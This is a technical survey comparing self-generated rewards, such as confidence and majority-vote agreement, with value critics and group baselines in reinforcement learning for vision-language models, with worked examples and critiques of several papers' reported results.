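# Model-generated rewards and self-assessment in multimodal reinforcement learning, compared with learned critics

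## Rewards, judges and value critics in training models that see

Reinforcement learning trains a model by sampling outputs from it, scoring them, and raising the probability of those that scored well. Developers use it widely on models that read images, and increasingly on models that generate them. The score, or reward, has usually come from a source outside the model, such as a person's preference, an answer key, or a second model that grades. A growing number of methods use a self-generated reward, which comes from the model being trained. It can be based, for example, on how often the model's own answers agree, or on the grade the model writes when prompted.

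Many of these methods also drop the value critic, a network that predicts the eventual reward while an output is still unfinished, and compare several finished outputs with each other instead. This changes how a reward turns into credit for particular steps. It is separate from the change in where the reward comes from, but the two are easily confused because they often appear in the same paper.

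### Models that read images and models that also make them

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and writes text. *Improving Vision-language Models with Perception-centric Process Reward Models* (2026) describes the typical design, which joins a visual encoder to a large language model. The encoder turns the image into vectors, and the language model reads them with the question and writes a chain of reasoning and an answer. Qwen-VL, InternVL and LLaVA are open examples. They output sequences of tokens (words or pieces of words), so training methods built for text-only language models carry over with few changes.

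A unified multimodal model both interprets and generates images. *Does Understanding Inform Generation in Unified Multimodal Models?* (2025) sorts existing designs into three types. Autoregressive models, such as Chameleon and Janus, turn images into tokens and predict them one after another, like words. Others, such as BAGEL, use a single transformer for text and images but generate the images by diffusion, which starts from noise and removes it step by step. In the third type, which includes Qwen-Image, a vision-language model processes the prompt and passes its internal states to a separate diffusion network, which generates the image.

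*What Generation Knows* (2026) describes persistent capability gaps between understanding and generation in models that do both, and little transfer from generation to understanding. With such a gap, a model could use its stronger ability to grade its weaker one.

### From reward to advantage

The policy is the model being trained, treated as a probability distribution $\pi_\theta(o \mid q)$ over outputs $o$ given an input $q$, where $\theta$ is the model's weights. A rollout is one complete output sampled from the policy. Within a rollout, the state $s_t$ is the image, the question and the text before token $t$, and the action $a_t$ is token $t$.

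In most work on reasoning, the model receives a single reward, at the end. This reward may come from a reward model, a separate network usually trained on human preferences between outputs, or from a rule, in which case it is called a verifiable reward. *Tulu 3* (2024), an open recipe for refining language models after their initial training, introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" for training in which a deterministic function checks the output and gives a fixed reward if the answer is right and none otherwise.

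Training on raw rewards works in principle but is noisy. A correct answer to a question that the policy nearly always gets right carries little news, yet it earns the same reward as a correct answer to a hard one. The remedy is to subtract a baseline, an estimate of the reward to expect anyway, and to train on the difference. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, give the standard definitions. The value $V_t$ is the average future reward from state $s_t$ under the current policy. $Q_t$ is the same average once the policy has committed to action $a_t$. The advantage is the gap between them:

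$$A_t = Q_t - V_t$$

Training then follows the policy gradient,

$$g = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t A_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big],$$

which raises the probability of tokens with positive advantage and lowers that of tokens with negative advantage. A baseline that does not depend on the action leaves the average gradient unchanged and, if it is a good one, reduces its variance. Nobody knows the true advantage, however, and the two main algorithms differ mostly in how they estimate it.

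### PPO and the value critic

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) comes from Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. Its concern is to take several training steps on the same batch of rollouts without letting the policy run off. Write $\rho_t$ for the probability of a token under the current weights divided by its probability under the weights that produced the rollout. PPO maximizes

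$$J_{\text{PPO}} = \mathbb{E}_t\Big[\min\big(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\; \text{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\big)\Big],$$

where $\hat{A}_t$ is the estimated advantage and $\epsilon$ is a small number, say 0.2. Take a token that had probability 0.10 when the policy sampled it and that turned out to have a positive advantage. The objective rises as training lifts that probability to 0.12, and beyond that point there is nothing more to gain. For a token with negative advantage the gain stops at 0.08. The minimum makes the clipping one-sided: if an update moves a good token's probability *down* past 0.08, the loss still counts in full and pulls it back. On seven simulated robot tasks, scaled so that a random policy scored 0 and the best result 1, the clipped version averaged 0.82. The same objective with neither clipping nor a penalty averaged −0.39.

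PPO normally gets its advantages from a value critic $V_\phi$, a second network that learns by squared error to predict future reward from a partial output. The basic quantity is the change in its forecast over one token,

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V_\phi(s_{t+1}) - V_\phi(s_t),$$

where $\gamma$ discounts later rewards (setting it to 1 turns discounting off). Generalized advantage estimation, the subject of the 2015 paper, adds up these changes with shrinking weights:

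$$\hat{A}_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^l \, \delta_{t+l}$$

The parameter $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets how much the advantage estimate relies on the critic. At $\lambda = 0$, a token's advantage is only the change it causes in the critic's forecast. This estimate has low variance, but every error in the critic directly affects the gradient. At $\lambda = 1$, the advantage is the total (discounted) reward minus $V_\phi(s_t)$. The critic then serves only as a baseline and cannot bias the result however poor it is, but the variance is higher. Schulman and colleagues consider bias more harmful than variance because more data reduces variance but not bias.

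The choice matters more for longer responses. With $\lambda = 0.95$ and no discount, the forecast error at the final token has a weight of $0.95^{100}$, about 0.006, for a token a hundred positions earlier. In a long chain of reasoning, the learning signal for early tokens therefore comes almost entirely through the critic's intermediate estimates.

### GRPO and the group average

The critic is also expensive. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which describes a mathematical language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, points out that it is typically about as large as the policy, with a matching burden of memory and computation. It is also hard to train well when the reward lands only on the last token and the critic must be accurate at every token. The replacement in that paper was Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each question the policy produces a group of $G$ rollouts, something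 scores them, and the group supplies its own baseline:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma},$$

where $r_i$ is the reward of rollout $i$, $\mu$ is the mean reward of the group and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation. Every token in rollout $i$ receives the same $\hat{A}_i$. The rest of the algorithm is close to PPO:

$$J_{\text{GRPO}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i}\frac{1}{L_i}\sum_{t} C_{i,t}\Big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

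Here $L_i$ is the number of tokens in rollout $i$, and $C_{i,t}$ is PPO's clipped term (the minimum in the formula for $J_{\text{PPO}}$) for token $t$ of that rollout, with $\hat{A}_i$ as the advantage. The last term is the KL penalty. Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another, here the policy from a frozen reference copy, usually the model before reinforcement learning. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty; the DeepSeekMath run used 0.04, with 64 rollouts per question. PPO for language models usually subtracts the penalty from the reward at every token, so it affects the advantages. GRPO puts it directly in the loss, so the advantages only compare rollouts within the group. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), KL penalties have become less common since the turn to reasoning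 and verifiable rewards, and many training codes switch them off. That may be harmless when there is an answer key, but it matters more with a self-generated reward, because the frozen copy can be one of the few fixed points in training.

Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to questions where the rewards hardly vary, which are the very easy and very hard ones. *Reinforced MLLM*, a survey of reinforcement learning for multimodal models (Zhou, Qiu and colleagues, 2025), explains that a variant called Dr. GRPO omits the division for this reason. The variant also drops the averaging over output length, because that averaging favours long wrong answers.

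*Back to Basics* (2024) applied leave-one-out baselines to language models. These baselines compare each rollout's reward with the average reward of the other rollouts in its group. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), or DPO, trains on pairs of better and worse answers with a simple classification-style loss instead of using reinforcement learning.

### Eight answers to one question about a chart

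Suppose the input is a bar chart and the question is how much sales rose between two years. The policy produces eight rollouts. Six reach the right number and get a reward of 1. In the other two, the policy misreads the scale of the vertical axis, and they get 0. The mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each correct rollout gets an advantage of (1 − 0.75)/0.433 = +0.577, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.75)/0.433 = −1.732. Advantages computed this way always sum to zero across the rollouts.

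GRPO assigns an advantage of −1.732 to every token of a wrong rollout. It therefore penalizes the correct choice of bars and the correct subtraction as much as the misreading of the axis. Conversely, a rollout that makes a mistake but reaches the right number by luck gets +0.577 on every token. Over many questions these errors in credit partly average out, since the correct choice of bars also appears in rewarded rollouts.

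If all eight rollouts are right or all are wrong, they earn the same reward. Every reward then equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. One well-known variant, DAPO, filters out such groups so that each batch contains only questions the model can learn from. This matters more when the reward is agreement with the group, because a unanimous group then gives no gradient even if its shared answer is wrong.

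A value critic could treat a wrong rollout differently. Suppose its forecast is 0.75 while the rollout is picking out the bars, falls to 0.10 at the token that misstates the scale, and stays there until the reward of 0 arrives. At $\lambda = 0$, the misreading gets −0.65, the final token gets −0.10, and every other token gets 0, which is close to how a teacher would mark it. At $\lambda = 1$, every token up to and including the misreading gets −0.75 and every later one gets −0.10. The critic then still penalizes the subtraction only lightly, but it no longer separates the error from the harmless text before it. Both results depend on the forecast falling at the right token, which requires the critic to read the axis correctly. A critic that began as a copy of the policy may well make the same mistake.

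Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026) write in *To Critic Or Not To Critic* that open-source developers largely abandoned value critics after DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model trained with GRPO. But in the paper's experiments, whether training works better with or without a critic depends on batch size and on the length and difficulty of the task.

### Two different things called a critic

In the vision-language literature, a "critic model" is typically a judge, meaning a model that reads outputs and writes a score or a verdict, such as which of two is better. *LLaVA-Critic-R1* (2025) uses the term this way. A judge may be a separate model or the policy itself. From here on, "critic" alone always means the value critic.

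A judge supplies the reward. A value critic supplies none; it forecasts the reward that something else will pay, and serves to divide credit among the steps. The two also fail differently. When a judge is wrong, the target of training moves, and a policy that optimizes perfectly will end up wherever the judge's mistakes lead. An inaccurate value critic leaves the target in place and makes the route to it noisier or, at low $\lambda$, crooked. (Bad enough bias can still strand the policy somewhere poor, so this is a difference in kind more than a guarantee of safety.)

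Finer credit assignment does not strictly require a value critic either. *DeepSeekMath* also tried GRPO with a process reward model, which scores each reasoning step. Each token's advantage was the sum of the normalized scores of the steps from that point on, and the baseline still came from the group.

### Four combinations

Training without a value critic still requires a reward. GRPO drops PPO's value network, but its rewards can come from either rules or a trained reward model. DeepSeek-R1 used rules, while the original GRPO experiments used a trained reward model. Even a specialist survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), blurs this distinction by describing GRPO as PPO without the value network and with a rule in place of the reward model.

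It is less obvious that a self-generated reward can work with a value critic, since nearly all the recent examples use group averages. Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Rewarding PPO*, supply a case from text-only models. They first fine-tuned a base model on human demonstrations and then rewarded each new output $y$ to a prompt $x$ by

$$\tilde{r}(x, y) = \log \frac{p_{\text{fine-tuned}}(y \mid x)}{p_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)},$$

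that is, by how much more probable the output had become through the fine-tuning. PPO then pushed the fine-tuned model further in the same direction, with no reward model and no preference labels. With the 7-billion-parameter model Mistral-7B, the average over four benchmarks went from 29.96 after fine-tuning alone to 32.43. That is a modest gain, and the method still needs demonstrations to start from. Zhang and colleagues add that GRPO or a leave-one-out baseline could replace PPO, which is the independence of the two choices in a sentence.

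Among group-average methods, *Vision-SR1* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) had a vision-language model describe the image before answering. The same model then tried the question again from the description alone, and the description earned a reward if the new answer was right. This tested whether the description was complete enough to use, but the reward was only partly self-generated because correctness still depended on a labelled answer.

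| Source of the reward | Baseline from a value critic | Baseline from a group average |
|---|---|---|
| External | *Tulu 3*: rule that checks the answer, PPO | *DeepSeekMath*: trained reward model, GRPO |
| Self-generated, wholly or partly | Zhang and colleagues: ratio of the model's own probabilities, PPO | Li and colleagues: re-answering from the model's own description, GRPO |

Vision-language models most commonly combine an external reward with a group-average baseline. The survey by Zhou and colleagues lists many models trained with GRPO, one (MM-Eureka) trained with a leave-one-out baseline, and one (LMM-R1) trained with PPO.

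### Why let a model supply its own reward

The idea in its current form goes back to *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), in which Yuan, Pang and colleagues had Llama 2 70B grade its own answers out of 5. They paired its best and worst answers, trained it on the pairs with DPO, and repeated the cycle. Its win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on a test of instruction following rose from 9.94% to 20.44% between the first and third versions, but its mathematics and logical reasoning did not improve.

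The most obvious attraction of self-assessment is its lower cost. Human annotation of images is slow and has to be redone for each new kind of image, while an external judge needs its own hardware. Li and colleagues estimate that running a judge locally occupies at least one graphics processor, and that calling a proprietary model for every rollout more than doubles the cost. The second pass in their own method lengthened a 20-step run of a 7-billion-parameter model on eight processors from about 10.5 hours to about 13.

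The other attraction is specific to models that see, because a reward on the final answer does little to supervise perception. In *On Asymmetric Optimization of Reasoning and Perception in Vision-Language Model Post-Training*, Wu, Lin and colleagues (2026) measured this effect using Sudoku grids and graph-colouring puzzles drawn as images. Because they generated the puzzles, they knew the correct transcription of each image and could score perception and reasoning separately. Over 2,500 rollouts in each setting, the final reward correlated with correct reasoning at 0.65 to 1.00 and with correct perception at only 0.34 to 0.43. The correlation with perception is weaker because a perfect reading of the puzzle earns no reward if the reasoning after it fails. When they added a reward for the transcription, accuracy on the whole task rose by up to 6.0 points.

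That experiment used true transcriptions, which real photographs and charts lack. Among the substitutes tested, which included scores from a teacher model, the best gave a gain of 2.2 points. Rewarding perception without labels can therefore help, and how much depends on how closely the substitute tracks what is in the picture. A model's own assessment of its reading is the easiest substitute to obtain, but it is also the most likely to share the reading's mistakes. Training on it can collapse, with the reward still climbing while accuracy falls.

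## Confidence and agreement among a model's own answers as rewards

A model can supply its own reward without grading its answers. Its output probabilities show how confident it was in each word, and several rollouts for one question show how often it reaches the same answer. Both signals need little extra computation, since the model already computes the probabilities and GRPO already samples a group of rollouts. Both assume that answers the model gives confidently or reaches repeatedly are usually right.

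### Confidence in a single output

The plainest measure is sequence probability, the probability that the policy gave to the output it produced. Taking the logarithm and dividing by the number of tokens $L$ keeps long outputs from scoring low merely for being long:

$$r_{\text{prob}}(o) = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{t=1}^{L} \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

Token entropy takes in every token the policy might have chosen as well as the one it did choose. With $M$ tokens in the vocabulary, the entropy at position $t$ and the reward are

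$$H_t = -\sum_{v=1}^{M} \pi_\theta(v \mid s_t)\log \pi_\theta(v \mid s_t), \qquad r_{\text{ent}}(o) = -\frac{1}{L}\sum_{t=1}^{L} H_t.$$

Low entropy means that the policy had few serious alternatives, so the minus sign makes confidence pay. Self-certainty measures how far the policy's distribution lies from the uniform distribution $U$, which gives every token the same probability:

$$r_{\text{cert}}(o) = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{t=1}^{L} D_{\text{KL}}\big(U \,\|\, \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s_t)\big) = -\frac{1}{LM}\sum_{t=1}^{L}\sum_{v=1}^{M} \log\big(M\,\pi_\theta(v \mid s_t)\big)$$

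The three measures can give different results. For example, a policy with a vocabulary of four tokens might pick a token to which it gave probability 0.7. If the other three tokens have probability 0.1 each, the entropy is 0.94 and the self-certainty is 0.43. If they have 0.29, 0.005 and 0.005, the entropy falls to 0.66 and the self-certainty rises to 1.66, although the chosen token's probability is unchanged. Self-certainty depends mostly on how little probability the policy gives to the unlikely tokens.

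These rewards don't require extracting a final answer, so they also work on free text such as captions. But no term in the formulas measures whether the text fits the image. The image affects the probabilities only through the policy's own reading of it, so a confident misreading scores as well as a confident correct reading. Bland or repetitive text also scores well because its tokens are easy to predict.

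An early attempt to repair this was *Calibrated Self-Rewarding Vision Language Models*, by Zhou, Fan and colleagues (2024). Their model wrote candidate answers sentence by sentence, and each sentence $s$ received the score

$$R(s) = \lambda R_I(s) + (1-\lambda) R_T(s).$$

Here $R_T$ is the probability that the model itself gave to the sentence, and $R_I$ measures how well the sentence matches the image. DPO then trained the model on its best and worst answers, and the cycle repeated. $R_I$ comes from CLIP, a pair of encoders that OpenAI trained on captioned pictures so that matching images and texts get similar vectors. Despite the method's name, the term that guards against misreading the image therefore comes from outside the policy. The two are not entirely separate, since the LLaVA model in these experiments already takes its image vectors from a CLIP encoder, but LLaVA does not use CLIP's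 text encoder or its comparison between image and text vectors.

### Agreement among several answers

Agreement rewards ignore the probabilities and count answers. For a group of $G$ rollouts with final answers $\hat{y}_1, \dots, \hat{y}_G$, let $p(y)$ be the share of the group that answered $y$, and let $y^*$ be the most frequent answer. The majority-vote reward is 1 for a match with $y^*$ and 0 otherwise, and the frequency reward is the share itself:

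$$r_i^{\text{maj}} = \mathbf{1}[\hat{y}_i = y^*], \qquad r_i^{\text{freq}} = p(\hat{y}_i)$$

Suppose eight rollouts answer the question about rising sales in a bar chart, and the correct rise is 30. Four rollouts answer 40, three answer 30 and one answers 35. The majority-vote reward gives 1 to each rollout that answered 40 and 0 to the rest. The frequency reward gives 0.5 to each rollout that answered 40, 0.375 to each that answered 30 and 0.125 to the one that answered 35. GRPO turns these rewards into the following advantages, shown beside those from an answer key.

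| Answer | Rollouts | Answer key | Majority vote | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 (wrong) | 4 | −0.77 | +1.00 | +0.77 |
| 30 (correct) | 3 | +1.29 | −1.00 | −0.26 |
| 35 (wrong) | 1 | −0.77 | −1.00 | −2.32 |

Both agreement rewards push the policy towards 40. The frequency reward penalizes the correct answer, 30, only about a quarter as much as the other reward does, because 30 was nearly as common as 40. It gives its largest penalty to 35, which was rare. The main argument for frequency rewards is that they penalize a common minority answer less, and some methods also correct the frequency with a judge's verdict. When there are only two distinct answers with unequal counts, both rewards produce the same advantages, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the difference in the size of the gap between reward levels.

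### Majority voting inside GRPO

*Unsupervised Post-Training for Multi-Modal LLM Reasoning via GRPO* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses the majority-vote reward in GRPO and leaves the rest of the algorithm unchanged. Its method, MM-UPT, extracts the final answer from each rollout with a fixed rule and treats the most frequent answer in the group as the label. It recomputes the label each time the policy samples a new group. A KL penalty with $\beta = 0.01$ discourages the policy from moving far from its starting point.

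The main experiments trained the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B on three sets of visual mathematics problems with the answers hidden. Geometry3K has about 2,100 multiple-choice questions, GeoQA has about 8,000 questions with free-form answers, and MMR1 has about 7,000 questions of both kinds, some of them about charts. The score is the average accuracy on four benchmarks (MathVision, MathVerse, MathVista and We-Math), and the model scored 49.47 before this training.

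| Training data | GRPO with true labels | MM-UPT without labels |
|---|---|---|
| Geometry3K | 53.22 | 51.23 |
| GeoQA | 51.65 | 51.97 |
| MMR1 | 53.17 | 53.17 |

When trained on MMR1, the model did as well overall with rewards from its own votes as with labels, but the results differed by benchmark. Training with labels scored higher on MathVision (29.01 against 26.15), which draws on mathematics competitions and is the hardest of the four benchmarks. MM-UPT, which uses the votes, scored higher on MathVista (72.90 against 71.40) and We-Math. These differences would fit a reward that can only promote answers the model already gives often, but the pattern is weak because MM-UPT scored higher on MathVision after training on GeoQA.

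How training uses the majority vote matters considerably. LMSI, an older method, fine-tunes the model on the rollouts that reached the majority answer. When Wei and colleagues tried it on the same three datasets, its best average was 49.97, barely above the starting score. The self-grading method of Yuan and colleagues reached at most 51.18. Wei and colleagues left Calibrated Self-Rewarding out of the comparison because they class it with methods that rely on external models.

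MM-UPT also improved models already trained with reinforcement learning. Training on Geometry3K raised the average score across four benchmarks from 52.63 to 54.07 for ThinkLite-VL-7B and from 53.10 to 53.78 for MM-Eureka-7B. It also raised Qwen2.5-VL-3B's average from 40.00 to 41.72. (The paper prints the starting average as 39.00, but the four scores average 40.00.) Both Qwen models lost more than a point on MathVerse.

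People wrote the questions used in these runs. In a further experiment, the model wrote its own questions from the images alone and then voted on the answers. The average scores were 52.32 with images from Geometry3K, 52.67 with GeoQA and 52.16 with MMR1. These were higher than the scores with human-written questions for the first two sets and a point lower for the third. This is surprisingly good, given that some of the generated questions referred to things that were not in the picture.

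MM-UPT failed on ThinkLite-11K, which contains only problems the model rarely gets right. Training on it lowered the model's scores on all four benchmarks, and the average fell from 49.47 to 44.11. Wei and colleagues therefore recommend MM-UPT as a refinement after training with labels, not as a replacement for it.

### Why agreement should track correctness, and when it does not

The classical argument for voting starts from a question with two possible answers. If each of ten samples is independently right with probability 0.7, more than half will be right with probability 0.85. If each is right with probability 0.3, that probability falls to 0.05. Voting amplifies the model's existing tendency, whether right or wrong, which is probably why ThinkLite-11K did such damage.

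Most questions have more than two possible answers, and the argument then needs three premises. One is that wrong answers should spread over many values while correct ones coincide, because there are many ways to go wrong. When this holds, the correct answer can win with well under half the vote. For example, at probability 0.4 it easily beats six wrong answers at 0.1 each. Such a spread is plausible for numerical answers, less so for multiple choice, and impossible for yes-or-no questions, which have only one wrong answer. MM-UPT gained least on Geometry3K, the multiple-choice dataset, although that is also by far the smallest of the three.

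A second premise is that the correct answer is the most common one. This is more likely when wrong answers are spread across many alternatives, but it fails if any single wrong answer is more common than the correct one. If a policy gives probability 0.35 to the correct answer and 0.40 to a particular wrong one, drawing more samples makes the vote more likely to select the wrong one, because majority voting estimates the policy's most probable answer.

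The third premise, that samples err independently, holds only in a narrow sense. Each rollout is a fresh draw, but all the draws share the same weights and the same image. Average accuracy doesn't show how much voting will help. Suppose two models each give the right answer 70% of the time. The first has a 0.7 chance of being right on every question, and voting over ten samples raises its accuracy to 85%. The second always answers the same 70% of the questions correctly and repeats the same wrong answer on each of the others, so voting doesn't change its accuracy.

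Visual input makes the second case more likely. All rollouts normally start from the same encoding of the image, and randomness enters only when the language model samples words. Suppose the marks on the chart's axis are 5 units apart, but a coarse encoding makes them look 10 apart. All eight rollouts then subtract correctly but report twice the true rise. The majority-vote and frequency rewards are 1 for every rollout, and the confidence rewards may also be high. GRPO gets no training signal from such a group, so the error remains. The outcome is worse if one rollout happens to read the axis correctly, because each wrong rollout then gets an advantage of +0.38 and the correct one gets −2.65.

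In *Program-Verified Self-Evolution for Vision-Language Models*, Heakl, Choi and colleagues (2026) asked human raters to check answers to 500 generated questions about photographs, charts, diagrams and infographics. Majority voting over five samples, with labels kept only when more than 30% of the samples agreed, produced correct labels 76.4% of the time. In one example, a photograph shows one mug, but three of the five answers count two. A reward that is wrong on about a quarter of questions can still help overall, but its mistakes are systematic, so they do not average out as random noise would.

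### Loops in which the model also writes the questions

MM-UPT generated its questions once, before training. In a self-evolving loop, the question writer is also trained and needs its own reward. Rewarding it for agreement among the solver's answers would soon lead it to write only trivial questions, so it is usually rewarded for questions on which the solver is uncertain.

He, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *VisPlay*, start two copies of one model, a Questioner and a Reasoner. The Questioner writes questions about an image, the Reasoner answers each of them several times, and $c$ is the share of the most frequent answer. The Questioner's reward is

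$$r = \max\Big(0,\; 1 - |2c - 1| - \lambda\,\frac{|C|}{G}\Big),$$

where $C$ is the cluster of near-identical questions to which this one belongs, $G$ is the number of questions written for the image, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for repetition. A badly formatted question gets 0. Before the penalty, a question earns the full reward at $c = 0.5$, half of it at 0.75 and nothing when the Reasoner is unanimous. The Questioner then stands still while the Reasoner trains with GRPO on questions whose $c$ lies between 0.25 and 0.75, with the majority answer as a fixed label. Only unlabelled images enter from outside, about 47,000 of them, along with the hand-set thresholds.

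This design favors the questions on which a vote is least reliable. He and colleagues estimate that the share of correct labels fell from 72% to 65% and then 61% over three rounds. They attribute the decline to harder questions, which the Questioner is rewarded for producing. The Reasoner still improved on the first round's questions, from 44.0% after the first round to 49.0% after the third.

The headline results are hard to rely on because several of the printed averages over seven benchmarks do not match the individual scores. The paper reports that the average rises from 30.61 to 47.27 for Qwen2.5-VL-3B and from 40.41 to 48.61 for the 7B model. Recalculating from the individual scores gives a rise from 30.2 to 48.8 for the 3B model and from 40.4 to 49.9 for the 7B. For a third model, MiMo-VL-7B, the paper reports a rise, but the recalculated average falls from 52.4 to 51.3.

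The starting scores are also oddly low. Qwen2.5-VL-7B begins at 23.10 on MMMU, about chance level for this college-level test with four choices per question. *EvoLMM* (Thawakar, Venkatraman and colleagues, 2025) reports 51.11 for the same model. The 3B model begins at 32.81 on HallusionBench, below chance for a yes-or-no test, and ends at 90.54. Some of the gain may therefore come from learning to answer in a form that the grader accepts. When HallusionBench is excluded, ordinary GRPO on human-labelled questions beats VisPlay by 1.8 points at 3B and 5.2 points at 7B.

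EvoLMM keeps the two roles, which it calls Proposer and Solver, and replaces the vote with a softened frequency reward. The Solver answers each question five times, and a rollout with answer $\hat{y}_i$ and $w_i$ words before that answer earns

$$r^{\text{solver}}_i = p(\hat{y}_i)^{0.7}\Big(1 - 0.1\max\Big\{0,\; \frac{w_i - 6}{6}\Big\}\Big).$$

The second factor discourages long answers, and quite severely. By this formula, a rollout with 66 words of reasoning earns nothing however well it agrees with the others. The Proposer's reward depends on the entropy of the five answers, $H = -\sum_y p(y)\log p(y)$:

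$$r^{\text{proposer}} = \exp\Big(-\frac{(H - 0.90)^2}{2 \times 0.35^2}\Big)$$

The Proposer's reward is 0.04 when the Solver's five answers are identical and 0.13 when all five differ. A split of three, one and one earns 0.99, close to the maximum. At least two of the five answers to such a question must be wrong, so the reward, much as in VisPlay, favors questions that the Solver often gets wrong.

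EvoLMM uses a moving average of past rewards as its baseline, rather than a value critic or a group average. This makes a misreading shared by every sample more harmful. Short answers that all agree earn a reward of 1 against a baseline below 1, so every rollout gets a positive advantage and training reinforces the shared mistake. The Proposer's reward discourages such questions, but only gradually.

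Thawakar and colleagues used EvoLMM to train Qwen2.5-VL-7B on about 6,000 unlabelled images, mostly of charts and diagrams. Its score rose from 84.00 to 86.70 on the chart test ChartQA and from 68.46 to 70.52 on MathVista, and its average over all eight benchmarks rose from 65.3 to 66.6. An all-or-nothing vote in the same loop gave an average of 65.0, slightly below the starting score, and they conclude that majority rewards are too brittle for multimodal reasoning. MM-UPT's results count against such a general conclusion, because majority votes worked there on the same model, even with generated questions. The two loops also differ in several other ways. EvoLMM trains on one question at a time with five samples and a moving average, and its early questions were often very poor. For example, "Count the shapes", asked about a bar chart, drew the answers 2, D, Yes, C and 2.

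EvoLMM was sensitive to its settings. With three samples per question the reward was noisy, and with twelve the Solver's answers became nearly identical and the Proposer drifted to questions that were too hard. Updating all the model's weights, instead of a small set of added ones, removed almost all of the gain. Thawakar and colleagues also report gains on InternVL3-8B, Gemma3-12B and Llama-3.2-11B. On four of the eight benchmarks, these gains are identical to the hundredth of a point for all three models (2.00 on MathVista, for example). That is a strange coincidence for separate training runs, so the gains are weak evidence that the method generalizes.

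Frequency rewards treat two rollouts with the same answer alike, even if one of them got there by luck. Sunil, Venmathimaran and Kavitha (2026), in *IREASONER*, therefore add a reward for agreement between the reasoning steps. The Solver numbers its steps. Among the rollouts that gave the majority answer, the method converts step $j$ of each rollout into a vector $e_{i,j}$ and averages these into a prototype $\mu_j$. A rollout's step reward is

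$$r_i^{\text{step}} = \rho \sum_j w_j \cos(e_{i,j}, \mu_j),$$

where the weights $w_j$ shrink from step to step, because the early steps usually describe the image, and $\rho$ grows with the size of the majority. The full reward is $(1-\lambda)\,r_i^{\text{ans}} + \lambda\, r_i^{\text{step}}$, with $r_i^{\text{ans}}$ much as in EvoLMM and $\lambda$ climbing from 0 to 0.7 during training. Again only images enter from outside (2,500 of them), plus the instruction to write numbered steps.

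iReasoner adds little, averaging 66.8 against 66.6 on EvoLMM's eight benchmarks. It is ahead on six and behind on ChartQA and MathVista. The step reward alone gives 65.5, hardly more than the original model's 65.3. Part of the reason may be how the method compares steps. It represents each step by the average of its token embeddings, which ignores word order, so "The red bar is taller than the blue bar" has practically the same vector as the same sentence with the colours swapped. The reward therefore measures shared vocabulary more than shared claims. Sunil and colleagues also acknowledge that when the majority is confidently wrong, rewarding its steps may reinforce the wrong reasoning as well as the wrong answer.

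### Settling the answer without a vote

Another way to avoid rewarding agreement on a wrong answer is to ask questions whose answers the training program already has. In *Vision-Zero*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) have copies of a model play a version of the party game "Who is the Spy?". Most players see one image, and the spy sees a slightly altered one. The players take turns giving clues about what they see, then vote on who the spy is. The program assigns the images, so it has a record of who the spy is and can check each vote by rule. A vote for the wrong player counts as wrong even if all the players agree. Training alternates between this voting stage and self-play in the clue rounds, where clues are judged only by their effect on the other players.

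The correct answer is known from how the images were made. Thawakar and colleagues point out that the image pairs come from automated rendering or from editing by outside systems such as GPT-4o and Gemini. Vision-Zero therefore needs no human labels, but it does need an external source of controlled differences, and it directly trains the ability to spot and describe them. In Thawakar and colleagues' comparison, the version using rendered scenes of simple shapes averaged 65.4 on the eight benchmarks, practically the same as the base model.

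Heakl and colleagues, whose audit of majority labels appears above, designed VQS to compute answers to questions about ordinary images. The model first parses each image into a structured record. The record is a table of values for a chart, a list of parts and arrows for a diagram, and a list of objects with their attributes and relations for a photograph. Hand-written programs then read the record, write a question and compute the answer. From one infographic, the model read 1,334 for China and 340 for the United States. A program used a template to generate a question about how much higher China's value was, then subtracted to get 994.

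A wrong record would still produce a wrong answer, so VQS filters the questions. The same model, now acting as a judge, looks at the image and answers yes or no to each fact that the program used. VQS drops the question if any fact fails. It also drops questions that the model can mostly answer without the image, and those that the solver gets right always or never. GRPO then trains the solver with the reward

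$$r = 0.9 \cdot \mathbf{1}[\hat{y} = a] + 0.1 \cdot \mathbf{1}[\text{correct format}],$$

where $a$ is the computed answer. The parser learns from the judge as well. It writes four records per image, and VQS fine-tunes it on the one with the largest share of confirmed facts, provided that this record clearly beats the average of the four.

In the human audit, 94.4% of VQS's answers were correct, compared with 76.4% for majority voting and 82.2% when the model judged whole answers. VQS was more accurate partly because it discarded more questions, keeping 76% of them while majority voting kept 92%. At these rates, 500 questions would yield about 21 wrong labels with VQS and about 109 with majority voting.

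Heakl and colleagues compared the loops on three sizes of a newer model, Qwen3-VL, over ten benchmarks. The table gives the change in average accuracy from each base model.

| Method | What enters besides unlabelled images | 2B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues: VisPlay | Hand-set thresholds | +0.26 | −0.23 | +0.21 |
| Thawakar and colleagues: EvoLMM | Hand-set difficulty and length targets | +0.32 | +0.19 | +0.28 |
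| Sunil and colleagues: iReasoner | The same, and a format for steps | +0.45 | +0.30 | +0.41 |
| Wang and colleagues: Vision-Zero | Image pairs with known differences | +0.78 | +0.49 | +0.65 |
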